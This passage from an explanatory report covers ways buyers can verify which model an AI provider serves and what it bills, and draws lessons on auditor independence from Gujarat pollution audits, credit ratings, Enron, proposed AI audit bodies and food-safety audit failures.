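A check that catches only 1 percent of bad answers is enough if the auditor checks many answers. The number of checks is calculated the same way as the number of requests in a covert audit. If the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the cheating entirely, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. If the provider cheats on 1 percent of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000.

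To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would allow three flagged answers per 3,000. A provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests would then have about a 35 percent chance of exceeding the limit each day, and would be very unlikely to stay within it for a month of daily checks.

Recording the scores reduced throughput by 1 percent or less. The checks took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answers, so running 3,000 checks takes as long as producing 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is a negligible load for a company that handles a billion requests a day, but too much for a host that handles 100,000, because it equals 12 to 27 days of the host's normal work.

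Guo and colleagues say the framework needs no trusted hardware, but the prototype they tested ran its checks inside a protected Intel processor. A buyer relying on that version still has to trust Intel, although the provider's GPUs need no special features. Replacing the processor with cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust Intel, but each check would take more computation, and the researchers did not measure how much more. They did not test overbilling either, but they argue mathematically that adding false tokens to a bill is a form of model substitution and that the same check would therefore catch it.

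### Why providers don't prove every answer

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The customer would not have to trust a chip maker or an auditor. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

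Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give four reasons for the cost:

- AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs use exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits, which the fastest parts of those chips were not built for.
- The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation as well as the weights. These values can take up far more space than the model.
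- The prover must commit to all this data cryptographically, which means hashing it or performing other expensive operations on it.
- Large models produce more of it than a GPU can hold, so the prover spends time moving data in and out.

Proving times are falling quickly. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM needed about 30 trillionths of a second per weight and token, while a newer system, FlashProve, needs 0.56 trillionths, counting only the weights the model actually uses. At those rates, proving 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights would fall from about 13 minutes to 15 seconds, partly because of faster hardware. But Song notes that FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-weight model, which would be fast enough for many uses. But as of August 12, 2026,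 it had not said which proof system it used, so outsiders could not check whether its proofs were sound.

Another problem besides speed is that most of these systems prove the behaviour of an integer version of the model, while real services use floating-point arithmetic. The two versions sometimes produce different tokens, and when they do, even an honest provider cannot give a valid proof of the answer it sent.

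Song's FlashProve-Next addresses both problems by checking randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation behind each answer. If half the pieces are wrong, each check has an even chance of landing on a correct one, so the provider passes 105 checks with a probability of $2^{-105}$. The proof uses this many checks because a provider could secretly retry it until it got a lucky draw. But at this setting a provider can skip just under half the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 percent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at the looser setting and with fewer checks, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

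### Deletion and training

When used only to identify the model, none of these methods shows what happens to a prompt afterwards. Attestation can help if the published software is written for that purpose. The customer encrypts the prompt so that only that software can read it, and anyone can inspect the code to see whether it stores the prompt or sends it elsewhere. The customer is still exposed to whatever the code permits. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* addresses one such case, in which the provider receives a report about a user's conversation. In its demonstration, the system recorded a signed declaration of the report before the provider received it, and the user could retrieve the same text.

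A promise not to train on data is harder to prove because it concerns something that did not happen. Cryptographers can prove that a training step used a declared set of data, but the proof takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step and would not rule out a second, undeclared training run. A customer could plant an invented fact in prompts and check whether later models reproduce it. If one did, that would be strong evidence of training, but a negative result would prove little because models fail to memorise much of their training data.

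Most buyers therefore rely on someone who has examined the company's records. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every examination covers security, but availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a buyer concerned about deletion needs to check which ones the report covers. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

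To check a deletion promise, the accountant might read the retention policy, inspect the settings of the program that erases old prompts, and look up a sample of prompts that should be gone. If the company has failed to erase 1 percent of all such prompts, a sample of 25 has a 78 percent chance of containing no failures. The accountant also examines only the systems in the company's own description, so a copy kept elsewhere could escape notice.

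ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and followed its own procedures. A company can meet these requirements and still serve a 4-bit model advertised as 16-bit if its procedures don't cover precision. Zhou and colleagues found that the standard's controls address most security goals only at this general management level. They also compared it with six other groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none obliges providers to let customers check which model answered them or whether the billed token count is right.

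### Choosing among them

| Method | What it shows | Whom the buyer must trust | Why a provider might offer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software and weights are running | Chip makers and whoever inspected the software | Attracts customers with confidential data |
| Recomputation with a shared seed | The tokens match a trusted copy's | Whoever runs the trusted copy | Costs almost nothing and finds the provider's own bugs |
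| IMMACULATE | Frequent cheating is unlikely | The auditor and, in the tested version, Intel | Keeps the weights secret at little cost to a large service |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced this answer | The cryptography and the proof software | Keeps the weights secret without special hardware |
| SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has controls or procedures and follows them where checked | The accountant or certifier, and the company's records | Business customers ask for it |

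A shared seed is probably the best starting point for a provider that hosts open models. It requires no new hardware, and the provider can use the same test to monitor its own service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug sometimes kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Honest hosts also have a commercial reason to supply evidence. Running a model at 16 bits costs more than secretly running it at 4, and if buyers can't tell the difference, the honest host loses sales to the cheaper one. A developer that is the only seller of its closed model has less to gain, which may be one reason the largest companies have been slow to offer attestation.

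## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company chooses and pays the accountant who writes its SOC 2 report. An accountant who reports a serious failure may lose the client, and other companies may go elsewhere too. Most audits work like this, whether they concern financial accounts, factory emissions or food safety.

A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation can be. Let $V$ be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, $q$ the chance that the client leaves after a bad report, $b$ the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and $D$ what exposure would cost the auditor. Hiding a failure pays when

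$qV > bD$.

Suppose the auditor earns $20,000 a year from the client, expects to keep the client for another five years, and would certainly lose it by reporting the failure. Hiding the failure then protects $100,000 in fees. If someone rechecks one audit in five and always detects a false report, exposure must cost the auditor more than $500,000 to deter the lie. If the client has no say in who audits it, the chance $q$ of losing the client by reporting the failure is zero, and the auditor gains nothing by lying unless the client pays a bribe.

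### An experiment with polluting factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

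The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors skipped some.

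Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment from 2009 on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 factories under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. **A fixed fee.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
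3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. A back-check is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully.
4. **An accuracy bonus, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

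To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely readings of that pollutant vary. They then averaged these differences over water pollutants and over air pollutants, and took the midpoint:

$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{water} + \bar{\Delta}_{air}}{2}$

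Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the scoring, so an auditor who read one water pollutant far too high and another equally far too low scored zero, the same as an auditor who matched every back-check. Anyone copying the scheme would do better to average the sizes of the errors, regardless of direction.

### What the auditors had been reporting

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers chose these factories partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems, so the results may not represent the whole state. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the factories met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent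 exceeded the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings met the limits, while about 56 percent of the back-check readings did. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Auditors were still not entirely honest, since 39 percent of their dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

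In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the factory was under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on hiring better auditors.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated effect, though the effect remains statistically significant.

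The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings that met the limits barely changed. These factories were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of the cases in which it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those less than one and a half times over. Honest reports seem to have changed a factory's behaviour only when it expected a penalty.

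### Why nobody knows which reform worked

Every factory in the new system got every part of the package, so the experiment can't show what each would have done alone. Testing the parts separately would have meant splitting 473 factories into several groups, each too small for a clear result.

The parts also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, those known for leniency stay in demand despite the back-checks. Random assignment at the old price would leave the auditor without enough money to take the samples. The higher fee didn't make honesty profitable by itself, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average payment rose by only about 21,000.

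The accuracy bonus is the only part with some evidence of its own. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at factories under the new system gradually declined. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at those factories, with no such jump under the old system. That suggests auditors became more willing to report high readings. But the researchers had not randomly assigned the bonus. They had also just reassigned auditors to factories and shown each auditor how the formula scored the previous year's readings. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

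Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and that the reduction in pollution was worth $7,300. According to 3ie, which supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. But the trial lasted only two years, and the people who do back-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### When borrowers began paying for ratings

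Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. John Moody began publishing such ratings in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid to read them. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The railway company Penn Central's default in 1970 had also made other borrowers more willing to pay for a rating that would reassure investors.

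Standard & Poor's switched to charging borrowers for company bond ratings in 1974, a few years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers, but its ratings rose to match once it charged them too. The rise was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the borrower.

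The comparison with Moody's rules out changes in the economy that affected both agencies, but not another change inside Standard & Poor's at the same time. It also doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong, since the earlier ones may have been too harsh. Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies that help with these problems. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities that bundled many debts. The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

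Going back to investor-paid ratings would create other problems. Investors who already own a bond don't want to see it downgraded, and few will pay for information that others can get free. Buyers of AI services have the second problem too, because if one customer pays to find out that a host is serving a 4-bit model, every other customer can use the finding for free.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

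Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One partner wrote in notes that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and the firm kept Enron. That November, Enron reduced the profits it had reported since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December.

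Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US Congress barred auditors from selling certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still sell tax advice with the approval of the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors. Congress also gave that committee, rather than the company's managers, the power to hire the auditor, and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of the audit every five years.

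These limits reduced what an auditor could lose by upsetting a client, but did not remove the conflict, because the company still pays its auditor. Andersen would have had reason to protect its $25 million audit fee even without the consulting. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued for making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

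Congress also set up an inspector of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It does not depend on winning clients, because public companies and brokerage firms must pay a fee to fund it. Canadian Accountant puts the total at $306 million after recent cuts. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits and record a serious deficiency, or Part I.A finding, when the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a finding, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

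| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The rates don't apply to all of a firm's audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte.

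For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 26 percent to 20 and then to 8. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts the last drop. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and he calculates that the odds of such a drop happening by chance alone are about 1 in 14,000. The SEC, which oversees the board, had recently cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chair and his chief of staff had both worked at EY. The board published a study in 2025 explaining the previous year's improvement, but it offered no explanation for the latest one.

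Kramer's calculation rules out luck, but not better audits, more lenient inspectors or the selection of easier audits to inspect. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings before publication, though he admits this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. The low rate is less unusual than the last few years suggest, since the four firms' rate was 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

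The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and the penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board's inspectors still found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This finding doesn't address Kramer's concern, which is about favours to the largest firms.

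Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges remeasured the pollution, so anyone with both sets of readings could see who had been wrong.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Many economists would expect auditors to be more honest than this account implies. An audit is worth buying only if people believe it, so an auditor that passes bad clients damages the credibility its clients pay for. Large firms with many clients should be especially careful, because a scandal over one client can make them lose all the others.

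Andersen fits the argument badly. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion a year, so a firm protecting its name should have been willing to lose the client. But the partners who handled Enron had much more at stake in that account than their colleagues did. The loss of its reputation destroyed Andersen within a year, too late to help Enron's shareholders. Bias may also be unintentional. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's affairs can't remain impartial, however hard they try.

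Ratings agencies were also few, large and well known when they began charging borrowers, but Standard & Poor's ratings still rose. Auditors in Gujarat had reputations too, but the factories that hired them often wanted a lenient auditor. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a record of accuracy could charge more, so reputation can give auditors some incentive to be accurate. That incentive is strongest when the people who choose the auditor want the truth and will eventually find out whether they got it.

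Enron's collapse exposed its auditor, but a customer who receives a slightly worse AI model for a year may not notice, and so may never learn that the auditor was wrong. However, anyone can repeat a test of a public AI service for a few dollars, provided the auditor publishes the method and the service hasn't changed. An auditor's reputation could then depend on how often its results hold up, much as the Gujarat bonus did.

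### The people who check AI services now

**Model makers.** Moonshot pays for its own tests of hosts that run its Kimi models. Because it made the models, it has the best possible access to the reference. It competes with those hosts, but it also has a reason to be fair, since badly run copies make Kimi look worse than it is. A larger problem is that the tool-call test uses Moonshot's own service as the standard, so it cannot find faults in that service.

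A gateway earns money from the traffic that passes through it, and it can time and compare every host on real requests. If it exposes a cheap host as a bad one, it may lose some of that traffic and be embarrassed for having listed the host. But customers can usually switch to another host of the same model without leaving the gateway, so it has less to lose than an auditor reporting on its only client. That does not give it a reason to publish evidence against itself, and Lin and colleagues found overbilling by gateways only because they had bought the services as customers.

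**Academics.** Universities and research grants pay for most academic audits, which need only an ordinary account. A provider can't fire these auditors, but it can close their accounts. Some researchers have ties to the companies they test. Percy Liang, for example, co-founded one of the hosts his team audited. Journals and conferences reward striking findings, which may encourage researchers to describe an ambiguous mismatch as fraud.

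Academics have little incentive to keep testing after they publish, although continued testing can reveal how updates change a service. In one early project, researchers at Stanford collected answers over several years from services that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sold for tasks such as recognising speech and images. According to Stanford HAI's *A Consumer Reports for AI Services* (2023), the price of a query varied by a factor of ten, and paying more did not always buy better answers. Some updates to speech recognition improved overall accuracy while making it worse for people with an accent, which a single audit before or after the update would have missed.

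**Benchmark organisations** test models regularly and publish the scores, and some of them also work for the companies whose models they score. As of February 2025, the research institute Epoch AI got most of its income from grants and donations, but it also had contracts with large AI companies such as Google (Epoch AI's *Our Funding*). OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge the score.

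**Accountancy firms** see internal records that customers can't, and the company they examine pays them. Andersen had the same arrangement with Enron, but this one has fewer safeguards because the PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokerage firms but not SOC 2 examinations. The profession requires firms to undergo peer review, but a firm usually picks and pays its own reviewer.

**Safety evaluators.** A few organisations test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Charities and AI companies each pay for some of this work. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an evaluator who takes no money from a company can depend on it, because the company decides who gets early access to its next model. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding risks losing that access. In the calculation above, $V$ therefore includes the value of future access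 as well as future fees.

Closer access can further weaken an auditor's independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

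Anthropic could also remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that the company would make those decisions on technical grounds alone. Having an independent person read the full report and rule on each deletion would partly answer that objection, but would not address the concern about the drinks.

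### AVERI's proposal

The fullest plan for independent AI audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of leading AI companies effective and universal. AVERI does not conduct audits, so it has no audit clients whose business it could lose.

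AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include charities, current and former employees of leading AI companies (but not executives), and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards auditors could check against. Several co-authors of AVERI's main paper work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business if companies adopted the paper's plan. These ties are not hidden, and people who know enough to write such a plan often work in the field, but readers should expect the co-authors to favour more auditing.

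Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Assurance level | Length | Typical access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its API, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, safety records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud |
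| 3, high | Several years | The weights, and authority to examine any part of the company | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the auditor's monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels concern safety and security claims, such as whether a company has protected its weights from theft or kept its model from helping with attacks. At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A customer could not infer from this that the system has the advertised context length or that the bill is correct. The two kinds of audit overlap at level 2, where auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the company has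 deployed the model they examined. Without that check, a company could submit a safer model for the audit than the one it sells.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they examine. They want people who move between auditors and AI companies to wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. They also want audit firms not to rely too heavily on one client. Other fields often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10 or 15 percent, which may be hard to meet when only a few companies build the most capable models.

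From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. The paper suggests insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large business customers or a levy on the industry, but recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence comparing them. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports on the risks they cover, but much less reason to care whether a host quietly serves a 4-bit model, since that is unlikely to lead to a claim.

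Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Kramer's doubts about the 2025 inspections are relevant to this proposal because a compulsory fee kept the board from needing clients but did not protect it from the officials who control its budget and membership. Publishing enough evidence for others to repeat the checks would give outsiders some protection if the inspector became too lenient.

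### A central pool for testing AI services

Auditing advertised specifications costs less and needs less cooperation from the provider than auditing safety. An auditor of AI services can usually buy access like any other customer, whereas a Gujarat factory had to let the auditor in. The provider therefore need not choose the auditor, pay the fee or even know about the audit. Gateways and large customers could pay into a shared pool, and its manager could assign endpoints to auditors at random.

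Testing 100 endpoints every month, and having a second auditor repeat a fifth of the tests, would cost about $39,000 a year in requests, at about $27 for each 840-request audit of the kind described earlier. Reference answers and the auditors' time would add to this, probably by much more than the cost of the requests. The second auditor would have to work within hours of the first, because a provider can change its service at any time. The manager could also pay a bonus to auditors who find planted faults without flagging endpoints that meet their specifications.

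Such a pool could not check promises about deletion or training, because the auditor needs the provider's permission to check those. But the provider could let its customers pick the auditor and agree on the fee in advance, so that the auditor would not depend on the company it is examining for its next contract.

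## What food audits miss and product testing finds

A company that buys food can check a supplier by inspecting its factory or testing its products. An inspector can see how workers make and store the food, but usually needs the supplier's permission and sees only one day's work. A tester only has to buy the food from a shop and test it in a laboratory, much as an auditor of an AI service can buy its answers.

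### A superior rating for a peanut plant

The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made peanut butter and peanut paste in Blakely, Georgia. Salmonella linked to its products made 714 people ill in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths, according to the US disease control agency's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (CDC, 2009).

AIB International, an auditing company, had rated the plant "superior" in 2007 and 2008. Food Engineering gives the March 2008 score as 910 out of 1,000. PCA paid for the audits because its customers required them, according to a press report quoted by Perishable Pundit. Kellogg, which made crackers with PCA's paste, relied on the results.

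The audits were supposed to cover the plant's cleanliness and condition, its compliance with federal manufacturing rules, and the results of its own tests for bacteria. Pink Sheet (2009) reported that PCA had found salmonella in those tests 12 times since 2007. AIB's president said his auditors saw such results only if the plant shared them. "They show us only what they want to show us," he said in a report reposted in Marler Blog's *Kellogg's Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America "an overall superior rating"*.

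When a product tested positive for salmonella, the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sometimes retested it, got a negative result and shipped it. Salmonella is often spread unevenly through a batch. If 5 percent of the possible samples contain it, a single retest will miss it 95 percent of the time. Retesting a flagged AI service can miss an intermittent fault in the same way.

The plant also had warning of at least one inspection. Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that investigated the outbreak, quoted a December 22, 2008 email in which an AIB auditor told the plant's manager that "we need to get your plant set up for any audit". Stupak said in his opening statement, which SooToday published, that the audit ended in a "superior" rating. But the inspection that produced the score of 910 took place nine months before the email, so this warning cannot explain that score.

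By contrast, Nestlé's own auditors found in 2002 that the Georgia plant had no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, and they saw rodent droppings and insects, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients*. The plant could have improved before AIB's audits five and six years later, but Nestlé also found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006. AIB rated that plant "superior" in 2008, and salmonella turned up there the following year, according to HeraldNet's *Food industry safety inspections challenged* (2009).

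PCA paid AIB's fee, which may have made AIB lenient, but another audit company, NSF, gave the Georgia plant 91 out of 100 in April 2008. Two auditors can make the same mistake if both rely on what the plant's managers choose to show them. The agreed scope included both hygiene and test results, so the fault lay in how the audits were carried out.

### A hazard outside the score

In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, spread the bacterium Listeria. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) reports that 147 people in 28 states fell ill, 33 people died and one woman had a miscarriage.

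The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes the audit done just before the outbreak. The farm hired Primus Labs from a large retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditors. Primus used a subcontractor, whose auditor spent about four hours at the packing facility on July 25, 2011, and gave it 96 percent, again a "superior" rating. On September 10, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arrived unannounced and found Listeria in 13 of 39 samples.

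The auditor had noticed one of the probable causes. In 2010 the farm had cooled its melons with chlorinated water, but by 2011 it was washing them in untreated water on equipment originally used for potatoes. The auditor noted on the front page of the report that the water contained no disinfectant, but deducted no points. Primus's policy was to deduct points only for violations of FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance for cantaloupes. The subcontractor's president told investigators that guidelines were "opinions". A more careful auditor following the same policy would have given the same score for the wash water.

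The policy may not excuse the whole audit. The FDA also found water pooling around equipment that was hard to clean, and the committee's account of the faults the auditor recorded doesn't mention the water or the cleaning problem. The farm's owners said they had replaced their old cooler because the previous year's auditor had warned that its recirculating water could spread contamination. That auditor told investigators he didn't remember whether he had given any advice. An FDA official said auditors who give such advice have an inherent conflict of interest.

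Buyers could learn little from a Primus pass, because 97.5 to 98.7 percent of its audits each year from 2008 to 2010 were passes. Suppose 5 percent of farms are dangerous and an auditor fails 2 percent of all farms. Even if every farm that fails is dangerous, about 3 percent of those that pass are dangerous. Buyers also seem to have largely ignored the faults listed in the reports. Managers at the farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower to fix something after it had passed an audit.

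An overall score for an AI service could mislead in the same way if the audit checked the model's identity but not the bill. Listing the untested items next to the score would at least warn the reader.

### Horse meat in beef burgers

In late 2012 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) tested whether beef products from supermarkets contained what their labels said. The laboratory extracted DNA from the food and copied selected pieces of it many times, which makes even tiny amounts detectable (FSAI, 2013).

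Ten of the 27 burger products contained horse DNA, though none of their labels mentioned horse meat. *Horsemeat Found in UK Beef Products* (SupplySide Supplement Journal, 2013) adds that 23 of the burgers contained pig DNA, as did 21 of 31 ready-made beef meals, such as lasagne. None of the meals contained horse DNA. The FSAI ran three rounds of tests before publishing the results on January 15, 2013. *Ireland recalls 10 mln burgers on horsemeat fears* (Pogatchnik, 2013) reported that an Irish processor recalled 10 million burgers the next day.

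Nine of the ten burgers that tested positive for horse DNA contained very little of it. One of these nine, sold by the supermarket chain Iceland, had 0.1 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Horse meat found in burgers*. In the tenth, from Tesco, horse meat made up about 29 percent of the beef content, FoodBev reported. Badly cleaned machines in a factory that handles both meats could leave a trace of horse in a burger, but not 29 percent. Sensitive tests of AI services also need to measure the size of any deviation, because small and large ones can have different causes.

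The sample revealed a problem but was too small to show how common it was. Even if the FSAI had chosen the 27 products at random, the true share of burgers with horse DNA could have been anywhere from about 19 to 58 percent.

Product testing also offered a quick way to check whether a processor had fixed the problem. An Irish minister told parliament that burgers that Liffey Meats, one of the processors, made between January 10 and 16 contained no horse DNA (Oireachtas, 2013).

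### What unannounced audits can fix

After the scandal, the British government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, to review the country's food supply. The recommendations in his final report, published in September 2014, included unannounced audits by the food industry, targeted testing, more sharing of intelligence and better ways for workers to report fraud (Hospitality & Catering News, 2014). He also wanted laboratories to use standard methods. He warned that the public laboratories that test food were in a fragile position (FoodNavigator, *Elliott Review calls for action to stop food fraud*).

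An unannounced audit helps when a factory could otherwise clean up or hide something before the auditor arrives, and it might have revealed more at PCA. At Jensen Farms, the auditor saw the untreated water on an arranged visit, so a surprise visit under the same scoring policy would have produced the same rating. In a burger factory, an unannounced auditor might find suspicious deliveries or invoices but could not reliably tell minced horse from minced beef by eye. That is presumably why Elliott wanted testing and intelligence as well.

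By the time of Elliott's report, British companies and officials had carried out more than 50,000 tests of meat without finding horse, according to Food Ingredients First's *Elliott Report*. The scandal and the testing may have deterred the fraud, but a test for horse cannot show whether cheats have switched to another ingredient.

### Weighing packages

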